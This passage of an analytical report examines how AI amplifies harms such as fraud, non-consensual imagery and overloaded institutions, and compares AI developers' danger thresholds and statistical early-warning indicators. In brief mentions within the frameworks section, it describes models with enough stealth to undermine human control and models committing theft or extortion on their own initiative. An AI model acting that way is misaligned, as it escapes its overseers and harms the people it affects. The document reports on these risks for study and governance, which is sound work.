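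The evidence on reversibility is mixed. X could restrict Grok within days, so that flood of images depended on one company's decision, but nobody can recall the image models that people have already downloaded. The test about a new target applies mainly to child abuse material. Police use such images to find and rescue children, and AI-generated images could send them looking for a child who doesn't exist. That would make the images less valuable as evidence. AI-generated images also harm any real child whose likeness they use. On the feedback test, public replies probably encouraged imitation, but the estimates of Grok's output don't measure this effect.

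Sexual imagery is the strongest case in the public records for a change in kind, because AI changed who can cause the harm and whether an old defence still works. The date of the change is less obvious, but it was under way by 2020, and the January 2026 episode was mainly an enormous increase in scale.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Scientists post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators screen the submissions. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month. The announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), explains that the work of writing a paper used to limit, in practice, how many one person could submit, and that AI has put that limit in doubt.

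| Month | Submissions | Average growth per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

In September 2026, arXiv received 63% more submissions than the roughly 24,700 it would have received if growth had continued at the earlier rate. Unlike the fraud figures, this is a clear departure from the earlier trend, although three months' figures can't show when it began. Submissions in the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi (2026), a scientist who opposes the limit.

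The limit may not reduce the total much. It applies only to the author who submits a paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. Most researchers also write far fewer than two papers a month, so the limit doesn't affect them, even if AI helps them write one more a year.

To analyse this kind of pressure, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues treat an institution as a processor of information with input, processing and feedback stages. People send in demands or evidence, the institution sorts and judges them, and then it explains its decisions clearly enough for people to challenge or learn from them. Problems at one stage spread to the others. They name two such problems, neither of which requires anyone to lie. A "congested bureaucracy" receives more than its staff can judge, and in an "epistemic flood" it becomes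 much easier to produce plausible material than to check it.

arXiv publishes good figures only for the input stage. The 40,363 submissions in September generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 papers, but Boboris gives no earlier figure for comparison. Gault (2026) reports that moderators are struggling to keep up. To know how close arXiv is to the limit in the queue model, we would also need the number of papers its moderators can handle, the backlog and the waiting time.

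arXiv's responses fit another of the predictions in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' paper, which is that an overloaded institution will add barriers, and that people with more resources will find them easier to get over. arXiv had already begun to require peer review for computer-science review articles and position papers, as The Decoder reported. In July 2026 it clarified that authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). Then it limited everyone. A large collaboration can share out its submissions, whereas a productive researcher working alone can't.

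Avasthi objects that, under the limit, how much science enters the record depends on volunteers' time and no longer on how much research is done. This is a strong objection, because some of the extra papers are good. A researcher who uses AI to run analyses overnight may really finish three studies in a month. The limit treats that researcher the same as someone who submits three worthless papers, and rejected papers count towards it too. But the alternative is to judge each paper, which moderators don't have time to do.

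By the scarce-input test, arXiv's problem has changed in kind. The effort of writing a paper used to limit the demands on moderators' time, and now arXiv has to limit them by rule. The problem also partly meets the new-target test, because a finished paper is now weaker evidence that someone spent months on the work. A feedback loop is plausible, since researchers who compete for jobs have a reason to publish more when their rivals do, but the submission figures don't establish one. The change has not proved irreversible so far. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools, so whether the limit remains after they improve will be a better test of reversibility.

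### Bug reports, public comments and fake calls

The programmers who maintain curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, had a similar problem on a much smaller scale. They paid rewards for reports of real security flaws. In January 2026 the lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the rewards would stop. He wrote that the share of reports identifying real vulnerabilities had fallen from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025, and he partly blamed AI-written reports.

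These percentages are more informative than a count of reports because they show how much reading it takes to find each real flaw. The team reads about seven reports per flaw when 15% are valid and 20 when 5% are, so the same number of volunteers can find only a third as many flaws, even if the total number of reports hasn't changed. Ending the rewards makes sense under the break-even model because it removes the gain from a speculative report when AI has already removed most of the effort of writing one, but it also gives honest researchers less reason to look. As with arXiv, a scarce input stopped limiting the problem, but the remedy was simple and the team could reinstate the rewards at any time.

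Measuring AI's effect on public consultations requires a comparison from before generative AI. When the US Federal Communications Commission consulted on its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million. People can therefore flood a consultation without a language model, so a high comment count today would be weak evidence that AI had changed anything.

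AI might still make such a flood of comments harder to deal with. Staff can group thousands of copies of the same text and read it once, but they have to read far more if every comment has its own wording and story. A useful record would therefore track how many comments arrive and how many of them staff can merge. Until agencies publish such figures, it is reasonable to regard a change in kind as theoretically likely but not yet demonstrated.

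Checking can take a lot of work even when the volume of fakes is low. In January 2024, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that tracing the source took a forensic investigation across several states. The case illustrates how much less work it takes to make a fake than to deal with one. But it isn't evidence of a threshold, because the authorities did find the source and a single investigation didn't overload anybody.

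### When the counting itself changes

Some of the sharpest changes in these records probably don't come from changes in crime. The number of people over 60 who complained to the FBI about phishing rose about 17-fold, from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while phishing complaints from people of all ages fell by a third. This divergence more likely reflects a change in how people file complaints, or in how the FBI classifies them, than a change in what criminals do.

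Other series can't be compared across the years that matter most. In 2025 the FBI stopped treating crimes against children as a separate type of crime and began using a label that it can add to any complaint. It counted 4,472 complaints in 2024 under the old system and 7,239 in 2025 under the new one, so comparing the two counts can't establish whether such crimes increased. The FBI's AI label has no data for earlier years. It was introduced more than two years after ChatGPT's release, so the series will never have a baseline from before the technology spread.

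Counts can also hide a rise, because every count in these records depends on people who have to take a complaint, look at an image or read a submission. Suppose a hotline's analysts can assess 1,000 reports a week. If weekly reports rise from 800 to 1,600, confirmed cases may rise at first and then stay flat because the analysts have no time to confirm more. Someone who saw only the confirmed cases would think the problem had stabilised when the hotline was overloaded. The number of reports still waiting would show the rise much better, but organisations seldom publish it.

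## Danger thresholds set by AI developers and regulators

AI developers try to act before harm happens by deciding which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. Most of their written thresholds concern weapons, hacking and AI that speeds up AI research. Some documents also cover manipulation, but fraud and polarisation hardly appear.

### Google DeepMind's capability levels

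Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on critical capability levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. To set a level, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. The framework has levels for three areas of misuse (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and for models that accelerate or automate AI research.

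Google tests a new model against these critical levels before its first release. It doesn't repeat the full assessment for every update, so it also sets alert thresholds to flag models that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose a critical level corresponded to 80 points on some test, and models gained up to 15 points between assessments. The alert threshold would then be 65. If a model reached 65, Google would analyze it more closely and prepare a response plan. The plan would usually involve more safeguards, but Google can move the alert threshold if it concludes the model is still far from the critical level.

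In April 2026 Google added tracked capability levels to catch less extreme risks sooner, according to that month's update to its post *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). One level covers weapons that could do significant but not severe harm. Another covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation to undermine human control.

Manipulation has no tracked level, so the framework has no category for manipulation risks between acceptable and potentially severe. A model that made scams 20% more successful would pass unless the extra harm counted as severe. Google may add more tracked levels, and it has other safety practices for lesser risks. But a tracked level would suit amplified fraud, which does significant harm long before it threatens a whole society.

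### What the manipulation level requires

Google introduced the critical level for manipulation in September 2025 and still calls it exploratory. A model reaches it if three things are true:

- it can change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially
- it can do so over the course of its interactions with them, in high-stakes situations that Google has identified
- the likely result is additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

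Laboratory experiments, including Google DeepMind's own, can test the first condition and part of the second. AI changed many people's minds in the 2026 persuasion contest, but the definition contains no number, so whether such effects are "substantial" is a matter of judgement. If it specified, say, a 20-point shift in opinion, testers could compare that with the 12.9 points in the contest and set the alert threshold between the two. Google may use figures internally, but outsiders can't check a model against the published wording.

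Whether a model meets the condition about severe harm depends on how many people it reaches, how long the effects last and whether banks or election officials step in, so the condition can't be tested on a model. Google has in effect put part of a harm threshold inside a capability threshold. This is more honest than treating persuasive ability as dangerous in itself, but experts have to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold by imagining what a society would do.

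### The case for modest security

Google also recommends a level of protection against theft for each kind of model. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could remove its safeguards. For manipulation, Google recommends "security level 2+", which takes a level defined by the research institute RAND and adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. It recommends the same level for models that can help with weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels for those that accelerate or automate AI research.

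Google gives two reasons for not recommending costlier security against manipulation: the harm would develop more slowly, and society could defend itself. The second reason is convincing for fraud, since a bank that delays suspicious transfers is protected whichever model wrote the messages. The slower pace is less reassuring, because it helps only if someone notices the harm, and slowly rising pressure can still cause a sudden change, as in the feedback model. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so the defences would have to work for as long as people used the model.

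A better argument for modest security is that theft may add little to what propagandists can already do. In the 2025 experiments, extra training made a small open model roughly as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o, so a propagandist with access to such models has little reason to steal a guarded one.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Persuasion was one of four risk categories in OpenAI's original safety framework, but the company removed it in April 2025. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

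The revised document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it closely:

- Plausible: there is a believable route from the ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Net new: people couldn't cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
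- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent it once the process has begun.

OpenAI concludes that persuasion doesn't meet its criteria, citing its definition of severe harm, but doesn't go through the criteria one by one. Under those criteria, fraud might well count as net new, since nobody in 2021 could hold a scam conversation for 1.5 cents. But it probably isn't severe enough, because Gallup estimated losses from all scams against American adults in 2025 at about $68 billion, and AI was involved in only some of those scams.

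OpenAI's requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable is a larger obstacle for accumulative risk, and excludes most of it by design. Damage that grows slowly and that a society can still repair meets neither condition. An accumulating harm would qualify only if someone could show in advance that it was heading for a point of no return, which can't be done with the existing evidence.

The thresholds also cover amplification. OpenAI distinguishes "High" capability, which significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, from "Critical" capability, which could open a qualitatively new one. This is close to the distinction between amplification and qualitative change. One way for a model to reach the High level for cybersecurity is to remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, which resembles the scarce-input test. The same reasoning would apply to scams, where the bottleneck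 was labour. Because the change is much the same in both cases, OpenAI seems to leave fraud off its list because the damage is not large or fast enough.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI hadn't even made persuasion a "research category". This is a strong objection, because OpenAI created research categories for risks that don't yet meet its criteria but deserve more study. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that the company might now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. OpenAI's explanation partly supports this reading, since the company says many of the problems need solutions at the level of society.

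### How European rules brought manipulation back

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and if it isn't, add safeguards and assess it again. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives harm to democratic processes as an example, and adds that signatories must write scenarios of how each risk could occur in the real world.

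OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. This covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The framework sets three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may be a better response than testing a model beforehand. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still lists only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as tracked categories.

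Monitoring is useful because developers can't measure exposure before anyone uses the model, and the field experiments found that exposure often matters more than persuasive skill. Account records can also reveal a scam compound or a propaganda office at work. But monitoring begins after the release decision, so it can't inform that decision. Each developer sees only its own users, and nobody can watch what people do with a model they have downloaded. Finding an operation also doesn't establish how many people it influenced.

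The Code therefore makes it harder for developers to ignore manipulation, but it does not define an acceptable level of risk. Each developer still decides that, so two developers could reach opposite conclusions about similar models.

### The Berkeley proposals

In February 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested broader limits in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They define intolerable risks to include severe economic loss, inequality and unwelcome changes in a society's values and norms, as well as threats to public safety and human rights. The harm can come from a chain of events or several failures at once. Their categories include persuasion and manipulation, discrimination, socioeconomic disruption and "toxicity", which covers sexual imagery made without consent.

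Unlike OpenAI's criteria, this definition can include accumulative risk. The Berkeley researchers want thresholds to account for smaller harms that compound, and they worry that developers who focus on future catastrophes will neglect the damage existing models do. They considered the effects of AI-generated misinformation already severe, though arguably not yet intolerable.

They also recommend a margin of safety, with developers acting when a model substantially increases a risk rather than waiting until the increase is severe. For models with downloadable weights, they suggest setting the limit at perhaps halfway to the ability of human experts. Persuasive AI has already matched human experts in timed text conversations.

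Another recommendation concerns uncertain test results. A developer could require that the average estimate, or more cautiously the top of the confidence interval, fall below the threshold. In Google DeepMind's policy experiments, the odds that people would donate money were 1.25 times as high after talking to a manipulative model as after reading cards, with a confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.58. If the limit were 1.5, the model would pass on the average but fail on the interval. The Berkeley researchers would run a larger study when the interval overlaps the limit like this. The cautious rule gives developers a reason to gather good evidence, because a small, imprecise experiment no longer makes a model look safe.

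One proposal divides responsibility between three groups. Independent researchers and civil society would assess how severe the harms to society are, governments would decide how much harm is acceptable, and developers would keep their models below that level. It makes sense for governments to set the limit, since a company has no special authority to decide how much polarisation a country should tolerate. The developers' part is harder, because no single developer can guarantee that a country stays below a given level of fraud. That also depends on every other model in use, and on banks and police.

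One precedent they mention that could help is the US regulator of medical devices, which considers how likely a device is to malfunction, how likely the malfunction is to hurt a patient, and how many patients are exposed. Capability thresholds leave out the number of people exposed, which may be the most important factor for persuasion and fraud.

### Who covers fraud and polarisation

| Document | Manipulation | Fraud | Polarisation |
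|---|---|---|---|
| Google's safety framework | Exploratory critical level, no tracked level | No level | No level |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Removed in 2025 | No category | No category |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Listed, without tiers | Not named | Not named; nearest is manipulation of public opinion |
| EU Code of Practice | Always assessed | Not one of the four required risks | Not one of the four; nearest is harm to democratic processes |
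| Berkeley proposals | Included | Nearest is severe economic loss | Nearest is unwelcome changes in norms |

Fraud is a crime everywhere, and developers close scammers' accounts, but they have not decided in advance how much a model could help scammers before they would have to hold it back. OpenAI's governance framework has a loss of control category that includes a model committing theft or extortion on its own initiative, but it has no category for people who use a model to steal.

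Its definition of severe harm also fits fraud badly. One benchmark is a loss of more than $1 billion from a single incident. AI-related complaints to the FBI for 2025 involved losses of $893 million across about 22,000 cases, or roughly $40,000 each. About 25,000 losses of that size would add up to $1 billion, but they would count only if someone treated them as one incident. That might be reasonable for a syndicate running one campaign, but hardly for thousands of unconnected criminals using the same model.

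Polarisation is even harder to fit into these documents. It can grow without any manipulation, as in the simulated legislature, and the best field evidence concerns the ranking of existing posts, which even a perfect manipulation threshold for chatbots would not cover.

### Working out marginal risk

Most of these documents rely at some point on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divide the assessment into six steps. They designed them for models with downloadable weights, but the steps work for others too. Applied to the phishing trial at the German university, they would look like this:

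1. Identify the threat. Criminals send staff personalised emails to steal passwords.
2. Establish the existing risk. Without AI, about 24% of recipients clicked on an expert's email, but each email took seven minutes to write.
3. Examine the existing defences. The university's filter caught one of 3,949 phishing emails.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. AI emails got fewer clicks than the expert's, but each click cost about 30 cents, compared with at least $1.08.
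5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. In a separate test, a language model identified 97% of phishing emails, at a cost of less than a cent each.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Neither phishing trial measured how often a click led to a loss, and the test of the language model included only 18 genuine emails.

The steps guard against two common mistakes: reporting only the AI's click rate, which leaves out that human experts did better, and comparing only click rates, which leaves out the difference in cost. They also show that the phishing evidence ends at the click, so it is too early to state the model's marginal risk in dollars with confidence.

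### The problem of a moving baseline

The result of such an assessment depends on what "without the model" means. Google defines its misuse levels relative to a world without generative AI, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 to decide whether a risk is net new. These baselines are fixed, but when the companies decide which safeguards are enough, they also consider what competitors have released. Google reasons that if other public models are just as capable and poorly protected, releasing its own adds little risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Under its own conditions, it must confirm that this has happened, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remain more protective than the rival.

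A baseline that moves with each release can hide accumulated harm. Suppose each new model adds 5% to the harm from fraud, compared with the models already available, and developers accept any increase below 10%. Ten releases in a row would pass, but together they would raise the harm by 63%, because 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63. Against a fixed baseline, the second release would fail, because the total increase would be 10.25%. If two companies took turns, each could truthfully say that its own five releases had added only 28%.

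*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls this a slippery slope, particularly for models with downloadable weights. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but a model that people have downloaded stays in the baseline permanently.

Developers can reply that they control only the risk they add. Suppose fraud would cause 100 units of harm a year without AI, causes 150 with existing models, and would cause 155 with a new model. Withholding the new model would prevent 5 units of harm, but the 50 added by existing models would continue, and users would lose any benefits the new model might bring. It would be strange to hold one company responsible for all 55 units that AI adds.

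The reply is right for a single release, but small additions can have large effects, as the queue model shows. In an office that can handle 100 cases a day, a 5% rise from 50 cases adds less than two minutes to the average time. The same percentage rise from 95 cases lengthens it from about five hours to four days. To tell which situation applies, a developer has to know how close the office is to its limit, which it can't learn by comparing its model with a competitor's.

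The two baselines are useful for different decisions. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm it would add, while a government deciding how many fraud investigators to hire needs to know the total harm. Companies currently have reasons to work out the first figure, but nobody has a clear duty to work out the second. A fixed baseline also becomes harder to use over time. Researchers would eventually struggle to find a scam, an office or a voter unaffected by AI, so they would have to estimate 2021 conditions instead of observing them.

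### A threshold that tests can register

Capability thresholds for hacking can be much clearer than this. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI first applied the rating in September 2026, to GPT-6 Astra. Expert-led testing had found that the model could discover unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and build working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

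The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested the model on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 runs. If its true success rate had been only 50%, its chance of succeeding in all of them would have been about 1 in 4,000.

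AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result shows the models' ability rather than what the public can do with them. The threshold is also still one of capability, and does not measure whether real organisations can withstand such attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to reconsider that question.

### Why manipulation has no equally clear test

Persuasion is a matter of degree and varies from person to person, unlike a network intrusion, which either succeeds or fails. To have a good chance of distinguishing a model that persuades 53% of opponents from one that persuades 48%, testers would need about 1,600 people for each model, so a test with twelve volunteers would reveal almost nothing. The results would also depend on the issue, the country and the year, so a score from British adults discussing tax policy might not apply to Indian voters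 a year later.

Testers can also simulate the target of a cyberattack much more faithfully than the target of persuasion. A simulated network can run the same software as a real company, and the model can attack it without restraint. Researchers who study persuasion have to use small donations and imaginary investments, then guess how the results apply outside the experiment.

A model that can break into a well-defended network unaided gives many people an ability that only a few had before. This makes more difference than a model surpassing the best human persuaders, because nearly everyone can already persuade someone of something.

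A developer could still set a threshold that is easy to recognise, such as the point where a model gets more strangers to follow its advice after a week of chatting than human partners do. AI passed that point in a small 2025 trial by Gressel and colleagues, but fraud figures for the same year show no visible break, so such a threshold would predict very little.

A threshold based on cost might predict more, since cheap trafficked labour has held back full automation. Developers could test whether a model can run a simulated scam from the first message to the payment, and compare the full cost, including fake accounts and moving the money, with what syndicates pay for labour. The result would be approximate and need regular updating. But a model that could run the scam for less than the labour costs would remove a current limit on criminals.

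## Indicators and statistical methods for detecting a threshold

Testers could work out the price at which a model becomes cheaper than trafficked labour, but they would need other data to learn whether fraud then changed. Evidence of a harm threshold appears in the records of banks, agencies, platforms and victims. Researchers can search those records for signs that a society is recovering more slowly from disturbances, which might warn them before the threshold is crossed. They can also look for a break in the trend, but they can find one only after it has happened. Both methods work only if someone has already collected the right figures, and continual monitoring is one of Kasirzadeh's four inputs for setting threshold values.

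### What to measure

Researchers explicitly proposed four of the indicators in the table as warning signs. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) suggests that slow recovery is a sign of a nearby tipping point. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing growth in harm with growth in use. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) lists patterns that might reveal harm across many conversations. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to search for coordinated accounts. The other four indicators follow from research on particular harms, but the researchers didn't propose them as warning signs.

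| Indicator | Harm | Data source | Proposed by or drawn from | Movement that would count | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per successful attack | Fraud, phishing | Field trials, prices criminals pay | Drawn from Herley; Heiding and colleagues | A lasting fall that makes people with little money worth targeting | Often leaves out costs such as bank accounts |
| Share of attacks run without human labour | Fraud, propaganda | Interviews with scam workers, AI companies' account records | Drawn from Gressel and colleagues | Full automation goes from rare to common | Investigators may catch mainly the clumsier operations |
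| Backlog and rejection rates | Overloaded institutions | Daily counts of arrivals, decisions and open cases | Drawn from Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Backlog keeps growing after a surge has ended | Staff cuts have the same effect, and stricter filters hide it |
| Coordination between accounts | False consensus | Platforms' data on posts and timing | Schroeder and colleagues | More groups of accounts that don't act independently | Real movements also coordinate |
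| Time to recover after an incident | Any harm with a tipping point | Frequent counts before and after each incident | Scheffer and colleagues | Similar incidents take longer and longer to fade | Incidents differ in size, and a busy office also recovers slowly |
| Trust in genuine evidence | Damage to shared knowledge | Repeated surveys using real and fake clips | Drawn from Baronchelli | People believe fewer real clips but no fewer fakes | The fakes may have become better |
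| Harm per use | Any harm from AI systems | Incident records and usage figures | Mengesha and colleagues | Harm grows faster than use | Reporting habits change |
| Patterns across conversations | Dependence, manipulation | Users' chat histories | Li and colleagues | More unwarranted agreement, narrower advice | Long use can also be helpful |

None of these sources sets a level at which to raise an alarm. The indicators are more useful in combination because they cover different stages between an AI tool and the harm it does. If AI were overloading a bank's fraud team, the cost per successful attack would fall first, then attempts would rise, and then the team's backlog of cases would grow. If the backlog grew while costs and attempts stayed the same, that would suggest another cause, such as staff cuts.

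A survey that asks only whether people trust what they see online can't show whether they have become more suspicious overall or worse at telling genuine clips from fakes. Suppose people believe 80% of genuine clips and 40% of fakes. If a year later they believe 60% and 20%, they have become more suspicious but can tell the two apart about as well as before. If they instead believe 60% of genuine clips and still 40% of fakes, the advantage of genuine clips over fakes has halved, from 40 percentage points to 20.

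### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

When a system is far from a tipping point, repair is much stronger than feedback, so disturbances fade quickly. As the system nears the tipping point, feedback nearly cancels repair and disturbances last longer, which scientists call critical slowing down. New disturbances then arrive before old ones have faded, and researchers can measure two effects of this overlap. Each day's figure becomes more like the previous day's (autocorrelation rises), and the disturbances add up, so the figures swing more widely (variance rises).

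Scheffer and colleagues show this with a simple equation:

x(t+1) = φx(t) + noise.

Here x is the distance from the normal level, such as the number of scam reports above or below average. The share of a disturbance that remains a day later is φ, which is also the autocorrelation from one day to the next. The noise is each day's new disturbance, with variance s². If V is the variance of x, the next day's variance is φ²V + s². In a steady state the two are equal, so V = φ²V + s², which gives

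V = s²/(1 − φ²).

When φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from 1.33s² to 5.3s², and the time a disturbance takes to shrink to less than a tenth of its size rises from four days to 22.

The method is appealing because researchers don't need to know where the threshold is or exactly what causes it. Scheffer and colleagues describe an analysis that found rising autocorrelation before each of eight abrupt changes in the ancient climate. They also suggest testing more directly by disturbing the system slightly and timing its recovery. An agency could do something similar without any risk by measuring how long it takes to clear the backlog after each public holiday.

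How early the warning comes depends on the system. In the feedback model, damage jumps at a pressure of about 0.66. A small disturbance takes only about 1.4 times as long to fade at a pressure of 0.6 as it does far from the threshold, and nearly three times as long at 0.65. Most of the slowing happens in the last tenth of the approach, when there may be little time left to act.

Slow recovery can also occur without a tipping point. An office that can handle 100 cases a day clears a backlog of 100 in two days when 50 new cases arrive daily, in ten days when 90 arrive, and in 100 days when 99 arrive. Slow recovery is therefore good evidence that an institution has little spare capacity, but much weaker evidence that it is about to change permanently.

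### False alarms and missing alarms

*Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews cases in which slowing and sudden change occur separately. In one predator-prey model, the variance of the population falls as the population approaches collapse. In other models, a change begins in one place and spreads, so the system as a whole tips without slowing down first. Something similar could happen if a swarm took over one small forum after another while national averages looked normal. A gradual, harmless change can also produce slowing, and a large enough shock can cause a collapse without warning. The overnight release of a powerful free tool might be such a shock.

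Another problem is that researchers often test the method by taking systems known to have collapsed and looking for warning signs in the preceding data. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations that could collapse only by chance, because nothing was pushing them towards a threshold. Many of the 266 that did collapse showed strongly rising variance and autocorrelation, more so than identical populations that survived. A run of bad luck carries a population steadily away from its normal level, which looks like slow recovery in the data.

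The title refers to a Californian trial in which the prosecution argued that a random person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description. That isn't the chance that a matching suspect is innocent, since a large city may contain several people who match. Similarly, finding warning signs before most known collapses doesn't show that a system with warning signs will probably collapse. To find that out, researchers also need to examine systems that survived. Studying only the elections or online communities that AI had supposedly ruined would be the same mistake.

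Stable systems can also produce the full set of signals without collapsing. Troude, Lera and colleagues (2024), in *Illusions of Criticality*, prove this for systems in which some parts influence others much more than the reverse. In these systems, a small disturbance can grow for a while before it dies out, and variance and autocorrelation rise in the meantime. They expect such one-sided influence to be common in social systems, and it is on social media, where a few accounts have most of the followers.

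Even a real signal is hard to detect in a short series. The FBI's yearly fraud totals from 2015 to 2025 provide 11 figures, and if the true autocorrelation were 0.5, an estimate from them could easily fall anywhere between 0 and 1. To reliably detect a rise from 0.5 to 0.6, researchers would need roughly 1,100 observations before the change and another 1,100 after it, or about three years of daily counts for each period. Few public records on AI harms have nearly that many observations.

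A test on beehives illustrates most of these difficulties. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) used temperature records from ten hives in northern Italy. Five had a severe mite infestation and eventually collapsed, while beekeepers treated the other five, which survived. The researchers scored each indicator by how well it separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Variance scored 0.32 on daily averages and 0.53 on readings every 20 minutes. Autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. A fall in average temperature did best, at 0.57 and 0.66, though with only ten hives all these scores are imprecise.

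Proverbio and colleagues also simulated a colony that was approaching a threshold. The signals appeared only after about 1,600 days of data, and a single year of data was never enough. Mites can destroy a colony within one or two years.

The average did better than the more sophisticated indicators partly because of the type of threshold. In the bee models, a colony shrinks smoothly to nothing, so its size is a warning, whereas the level of damage in the feedback model gives little warning. Nobody knows which type, if either, describes public trust or an overloaded court, so it would be sensible to track both the level and the speed of recovery.

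### Tests on tweets, searches and share prices

The most encouraging test on social data comes from *Critical dynamics in population vaccinating behavior* (Pananos, Bury and colleagues, 2017), which studied tweets and Google searches about measles before and after the 2014–15 outbreak at Disneyland in California. The paper argues that social pressure keeps most parents vaccinating until worry about the vaccine passes a tipping point, after which vaccination could collapse. In Californian tweets that favoured the vaccine, variance and autocorrelation rose for several years before the outbreak and fell afterwards, as fear of measles drove people back towards vaccination. Growth in the number of Twitter users could explain the rise but not the fall.

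The other results were less consistent. Among tweets that opposed the vaccine, autocorrelation rose before the outbreak in only one of three datasets. When the researchers counted favourable tweets by week instead of by day, autocorrelation showed no trend or tended to fall, perhaps because most topics on social media last less than a day. Even in their mathematical model, only about two-thirds of runs produced the expected rise and fall in each indicator. The study also covered only one episode, chosen because an outbreak had occurred, and the feared collapse in vaccination never happened. It is reasonable evidence that opinion can slow down in the predicted way, but it can't show how often such a signal would be accurate.

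According to *Network resilience* (2020), human responses can partly mute these warning signals, and a signal may come before either collapse or recovery. If a government responded successfully to a warning, the warning would look like a false alarm.

*Critical Transitions in Social Network Activity* (Kuehn, Martens and Romero, 2013) tested whether the warning signals of a tipping point appear in social data, using hashtags for events with known dates. Two of these signals, variance and autocorrelation, rose in the use of the Halloween, Thanksgiving and Christmas hashtags as each day approached. But people talk about Christmas more as it gets closer without any tipping point being involved, so the result also shows how easily ordinary anticipation can resemble a warning.

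Financial markets have much longer records. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, examined five American and European share indices and found that variance rose before major crashes but autocorrelation did not rise meaningfully. In 115 years of data on the Dow Jones index, they found 16 periods of strongly rising variance. Nine preceded a crash or smaller crisis by three months to five years, and seven were false alarms. *Are Critical Slowing Down Indicators Useful to Detect Financial Crises?* also reports weak signals in the main share indices before the global financial crisis.

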